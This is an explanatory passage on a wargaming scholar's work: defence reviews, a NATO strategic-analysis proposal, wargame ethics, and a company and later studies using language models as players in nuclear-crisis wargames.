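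In its October response, published by the House of Commons Defence Committee, the government said that the Ministry of Defence had used evidence and expertise from both bodies. It said that findings from existing Dstl wargames had informed the ministry's risk assessment and development of military capability, and that the wargaming centre had helped shape a senior exercise in September. This was a substantive answer about the two bodies, but it included no example of a conclusion that a wargame had changed. The government was vaguer about challenging assumptions, mentioning workshops, wide consultation and internal "mechanisms" that it did not describe.

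Better analysis might not have changed the review much. A former official told the committee in confidence that politicians tend to treat defence reviews as a search for compromises that satisfy as many interests as possible. Barzashka would soon face the same problem at NATO, where thirty governments had to agree.

### A proposal for NATO

Koster had just stepped down as the Dutch ambassador for security policy and cyber, and had earlier directed defence policy on NATO's International Staff. His essay with Barzashka, *Revitalize NATO's grand strategy*, appeared in October 2020 in a collection from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Koster and Barzashka (2020) argued that the alliance lacked a common plan for using its political, economic and military tools together. Its Strategic Concept, the document that sets out the threats to NATO and its responses, dated from 2010.

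Since then, NATO had responded to Russia's annexation of Crimea with piecemeal measures such as new deployments and more exercises. Koster and Barzashka thought these prepared it for an open conventional attack, but left it without the authority to respond well to hostile campaigns short of war. Allies would also face hard choices if a failing Russian attack led Moscow to consider limited nuclear use. Allies had avoided rewriting the Strategic Concept because it would bring their disagreements into the open. NATO's secretary general had appointed a Reflection Group to prepare for a rewrite, but its ten members gave their own views rather than those of the thirty governments.

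Koster and Barzashka therefore proposed an intermediate step before formal negotiations, a "collective strategic analysis" by all thirty allies. The analysis would show how its conclusions followed from its premises and leave a record for outsiders to review. Its main task would be to develop and test theories of success for peacetime, crisis and war. For example, a government might believe that moving troops east early in a crisis would persuade Russia to hold back. Once it states that belief openly, others can ask why Russia wouldn't see the move as preparation for an attack. Stringer made a related complaint about Britain, telling the House of Lords' International Relations and Defence Committee that defence had not been continually re-evaluating its "theory of winning".

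A net assessment would then compare the allies' theories with those of their rivals over time. This goes beyond an intelligence assessment of the threat, which describes Russia's forces and perhaps its intentions but not how NATO would fare against them. Koster and Barzashka also cited the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that winning means gaining by one's own values, which bargaining with an opponent can achieve. They concluded that countering every Russian aim would be impossible and that trying to might backfire.

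Wargames would supply much of the evidence. Organisers would start with a realistic grey-zone crisis involving Russia, such as the one Barzashka had used in 2018. Each ally would state its own objectives, the objectives it thought the alliance should share, and what it would do. Officials and experts would then work through the likely consequences of acting and of doing nothing. The allies could repeat the game with different people and scenarios to learn where their objectives tended to agree or conflict, and use the results as a common starting point for negotiation. Koster and Barzashka thought the work suited Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that plans for the future, provided the governments stayed in charge.

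They acknowledged that the process wouldn't remove all the differences between allies. In a podcast about the essay, summarised in the Atlantic Council's *Revitalize NATO's grand strategy* (2021), Koster described how hard it is to get governments to consider collective security before their national interests. The same difficulty could undermine the wargames. A government that played honestly might reveal that it would hesitate to defend an ally, which would alarm that ally and help Russia if the result leaked. Pretending to be a loyal partner would be safer. Outside review would increase the risk of a leak.

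Vague language can also be useful because it lets governments sign a document they interpret differently. But as Koster and Barzashka pointed out, military planners can struggle to turn a political compromise into a strategy. They had a good case that analysis would help allies understand their disagreements. Their claim that it would create consensus had less support, because a game could just as easily show that two allies wanted incompatible things.

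In May 2021 the NATO Defense College's *NDC Policy Brief No.09/21 on 'Net assessment'* cited the essay among several calls for the alliance to expand its net assessment. Another came from the Reflection Group, so the general idea had support well beyond Koster and Barzashka. But this support did not mean that thirty governments had agreed to test their strategies together. By the time NATO adopted a new Strategic Concept in June 2022, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months earlier had narrowed many of the differences over Russia that the analysis was supposed to address.

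### Teaching, integrity and ethics

The Network expanded its teaching in March 2021. Banks and Hirst, a scholar of the American military's use of games, began a master's module in wargame design and analysis. The Network also offered short courses on using wargames in research and education, according to King's College London's *King's Wargaming Network launches new educational programme* (2021). Nettleship took over the training that Barzashka had started in 2017.

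That June, Barzashka and Banks spoke at Connections US, a professional wargaming conference. They mainly argued that wargamers should follow the principles of integrity and ethics that already apply to other academic work, although King's announced their proposals as new standards. Barzashka called for more fundamental research and more opportunities to study wargaming and publish on it. King's College London's *Security Studies Academics Outline New Wargaming Integrity and Ethics Standards* (2021) reported that she also wanted institutions to act when people's conduct fell short. Publication matters because the same small team often designs a game, runs it and interprets the results. If the methods stay private, nobody else can tell whether the team steered the players towards the answer it expected.

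Enforcing integrity also requires some agreement on what counts as good work, and the field had little. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) found that scholars still had little guidance on using wargames in political science. Banks focuses on this problem in his own research, which includes how to evaluate wargames as a research method and what part subject experts should play in them (King's College London, *David Banks*).

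In his part of the talk, Banks said that instructors often see educational games as fun, team-building activities and overlook the ethical issues, including whether to require students to play immersive games about conflict. Hirst's work helps explain the concern. She argues that wargames affect players' emotions as well as their thinking, and that the American military uses players' absorption in the games to instil doctrine. A student who has lived through a war may find it much harder to act one out than to read about it, and can't freely refuse if the grade depends on taking part. Offering another assignment would solve much of this problem, but it wouldn't help students who take part willingly and are upset by the game.

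Barzashka had stepped down as managing director by 1 December 2022, when she gave the Network's fourth-anniversary lecture, the first in an annual series on wargaming research at King's. King's announced that she would review the history of wargaming there and the state of the discipline, and discuss how wargames could help Britain and its NATO allies gain a strategic advantage. The goals of research and strategic advantage can conflict, because researchers need to publish their methods and results so that others can check them, while a government that learns something useful about a rival from a wargame has good reason to keep it secret.

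## Government projects, a company and an article on AI in wargames, from 2022

When Barzashka gave the Network's anniversary lecture in December 2022, King's College London introduced her as chief executive and co-founder of Strand Analytica, a US-UK startup that applies technology to wargaming for defence and national security. David Banks chaired the lecture and continued to lead the Network. An undated staff page at King's lists him as the Network's academic director and a senior lecturer in wargaming.

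### Work for government and a new company

According to her author page at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Barzashka led projects for the Ministry of Defence's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge and advised the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the British government. The Ministry of Defence office carries out net assessments of Britain and its rivals and questions the ministry's own plans and assumptions. The Commons Defence Committee had pressed the government on both tasks in 2020, partly because of Barzashka's evidence.

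Little is public about what these projects covered or when she did them. King's mentioned studies for the Ministry of Defence in its lecture notice, so some of her work for the ministry dates from before December 2022. The Bulletin page places the government projects after her doctorate, but it is unreliable on the order of events. It also places her 2020 evidence to Parliament after the doctorate, yet King's College London still left out the title "Dr" when it reported her talk on research ethics in June 2021, which suggests she had not yet received it. Government departments seldom publish such work, and outsiders can't check it as she had wanted them to be able to check analytical wargames.

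The same page lists her as chief executive and board chair of a multinational defence technology startup. It connects the company with her experience at Stanford University and in Silicon Valley, but does not describe what she did there. The page is undated and does not name the company, but the description fits Strand Analytica. The most recent dated record of her role comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Deterrence Adaptation and the Strategy of Denial* (Albertson, 2026), a reading list for an exercise that ran from 30 June to 1 July, lists her as the company's chief executive and co-founder.

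### The case for mixing AI with human players

In December 2023 Barzashka published two articles on artificial intelligence in wargames. One, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), called the combination "a dangerous mix that needs ethical oversight". She thought that combining AI's analytical power with the human creativity of wargames could help a country deter or win future wars, but only with ethical standards, accountability and oversight. Her article for RUSI's journal, *Seeking Strategic Advantage* (2023), considered whether AI might replace human games altogether, and whether a selective mix of people and machines could combine the strengths of both.

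Barzashka's earlier work shows the appeal of using language models in wargames. Her games at King's were realistic but hard to repeat. A language model can read a detailed scenario, write out a decision with reasons, and repeat the exercise a thousand times, which human players such as retired ambassadors would not do.

Some of the risks are those of AI in general. Her RUSI article cites research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up fluently, and a news report about a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it was sexist. In a wargame, a model acting as umpire might invent a missile's range and so decide a battle, and a model that has learned about Russia mainly from Western writing may play Russia as Western writers expect it to behave.

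Her call for standards extends the integrity and ethics proposals she and Banks made in 2021, which relied on institutions acting when people's conduct fell short. An institution can't discipline a model, so responsibility for what it does in a game has to fall on the designer who wrote its instructions, the company that supplied it, or the official who used the result. Checking the work also takes more than it did with human players, because a reviewer would want to know which version of the model the team used, what documents they gave it, how many times they ran the game and whether they discarded any runs.

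By then Barzashka was also selling wargaming technology, and any serious oversight would cover her company. Selling the technology gave her practical knowledge of the problem and a commercial interest in the benefits she described.

### Bestias at Livermore

Livermore's Center for Global Security Research used Strand Analytica's wargaming platform, Bestias, for a workshop on 4 and 5 February 2026. The centre's director, Brad Roberts, had been one of the discussants for Barzashka's report on her King's games in 2018. The workshop's reading list, in *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Potter, Buchanan and Wesson, 2026), included a 2019 essay in which Barzashka argued that properly designed wargames can be a social scientific method in their own right. According to the list, few games had met that standard, and Bestias was built for repeated games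 whose results add up over time.

The workshop was about "theories of victory", which are closely related to the theories of success that Barzashka and Koster had wanted NATO to test. Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues (2026), in a summary with the same title as the reading list, describe a scenario with three wars at once. Russia moves into a Baltic state and uses four nuclear weapons against NATO when the fighting goes badly. North Korea attacks the South, secretly uses biological weapons and sets off a nuclear explosion as a warning. China prepares to invade Taiwan and does so by the last move.

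Before the workshop, each participant played the game alone as the United States. At three points the player had to choose whether to escalate, de-escalate, keep fighting at the same level or end the conflicts. AI played the adversaries ("Red") and the allies ("Green"). The 106 complete playthroughs, including the AI players' actions, produced 10,900 data points.

That is far more repetition than the two main events of 2017 and 2018 provided. But the 10,900 data points come to about 103 per playthrough, and the 106 players made three main decisions each for the United States, or 318 in total. Data points from one person's game are not independent, so the sample for judging how people behave is closer to 106 than to 10,900.

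Half the players escalated at the first decision, and they clearly preferred conventional weapons to nuclear ones. Later, players more often kept fighting at the same level, though they had only low to moderate hope that it would work. No option was consistently more successful than the others. The four labels also obscured many differences in what players meant to do. Players understood "escalate" differently, and many wanted to do one thing in Europe and another in Asia, which a single choice didn't allow.

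Because every player received the same scenario and prompts, the results show how much informed people disagree about a crisis. As with the King's games, the results can't show what made someone escalate. To test that, the designers would have to vary the crisis, for example by giving some players insistent allies and others quiet ones. A platform like Bestias should make such experiments much cheaper than they were at the Defence Academy.

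At the workshop, participants drew random roles and played each decision again in private. A few of them first played openly as panellists, explaining their choices to the room, and Buchanan and colleagues note that this informed how the others played. The open play probably improved the discussion, but it also weakened the private choices as evidence, because one persuasive panellist could influence many of them.

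The AI players mostly kept fighting at the same level, sometimes de-escalated, and escalated less as the game went on. AI playing Red rarely escalated at all, so some participants asked what it had been trained on and which commercial models it used. Its core training material was the centre's own publications and the workshop reading list, with some strategy documents added for particular countries. The AI's portrayal of Russia was therefore based largely on material that American deterrence specialists had compiled. The AI players also varied in how well they absorbed this material.

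By the end, the human experts playing Red were bolder than the AI. Their Russia launched a campaign to take Kyiv, and their China went to war over Taiwan and used nuclear weapons against American warships, sinking an aircraft carrier. But the scenario was already heading towards an invasion of Taiwan, and the experts had spent two days talking to one another, so the comparison does not show that the AI was too timid. Participants did not fully answer the last session's question about where human and AI play had diverged.

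They also disagreed about how to improve the game. Some wanted more open-ended options, while others wanted tighter rules to make the data easier to compare. Most saw potential in AI, but a minority doubted that playing against AI was a good proxy for dealing with people. The organisers planned a series of online games using different methods to compare the results. They said that Bestias would make more use of AI simulations, and invited participants to work with Strand Analytica on designing "AI strategists". According to Albertson's reading list, Bestias was used again at the summer exercise, although the list's entry on the platform repeats the January wording almost exactly.

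### Models in place of people

Other organisations were trying similar things. On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) gives the aim as finding out whether people and AI can work together in military wargames, and what the centre would need before using AI in its own training and planning. The organisers put AI into every part of the game at once, which is a good way to find practical problems quickly but makes it hard to tell which part was responsible if the game goes well or badly.

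Using AI as a player is more disputed. An article in Defense One (2025) accepted that AI can extend wargaming where there are clear measures of effectiveness and other tools to check the results. It warned that using AI to impersonate an enemy decision-maker risks a "mirage of knowledge". Nuclear crises are about the worst case by this standard, because there is no record of limited nuclear wars to compare with a simulation.

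In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's published a study in which language models played out nuclear crises against each other over many turns. Each model had to reflect on the situation, then forecast, then act. The defence magazine War on the Rocks praised this design as an improvement on asking a model once whether it would escalate. But it rejected two popular readings of the study, that it proved AI would introduce dangerous new paths to escalation into military systems and that it made cheap, large-scale automated wargaming possible. War on the Rocks argued that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflict. Payne had similarly said that such games can teach us about machine psychology.

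Running the model more times does not answer this objection. Suppose a model escalates in 10 percent of games and experienced officials would do so in 40 percent. A thousand runs would place the model's rate between about 8 and 12 percent, but would not show how far that is from the officials' rate. The only way to discover the gap is to have people play the same crisis under the same conditions, which requires the human players the model was supposed to replace.

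Even the models' behaviour is poorly understood. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI players to simulate a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, and concluded that the source of AI escalation is still unknown. It is also unclear why the Red players at Livermore were cautious. Their restraint might have come from the commercial models, the reading list, the instructions or the scenario, and a single set of games can't separate these. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a game would not capture how strange people are.

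That seems too strong as a general rule. A model can be useful for trying out a scenario before the real players arrive, or for suggesting moves they may have overlooked, without capturing everything about people. The standard should be higher when more depends on the result. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sets a very high one for games that inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response. None should use language models without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for that purpose. One of Matlin's reasons is that a model can write both a player's move and the umpire's account of what happened next, so its errors become facts in the game. For now, Matlin would use open-ended wargames to stress-test the AI systems themselves. On that view, if a model starts a nuclear war in a game, its developers can learn something about the model,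 but the result is very little help to a defence ministry trying to understand Russia.
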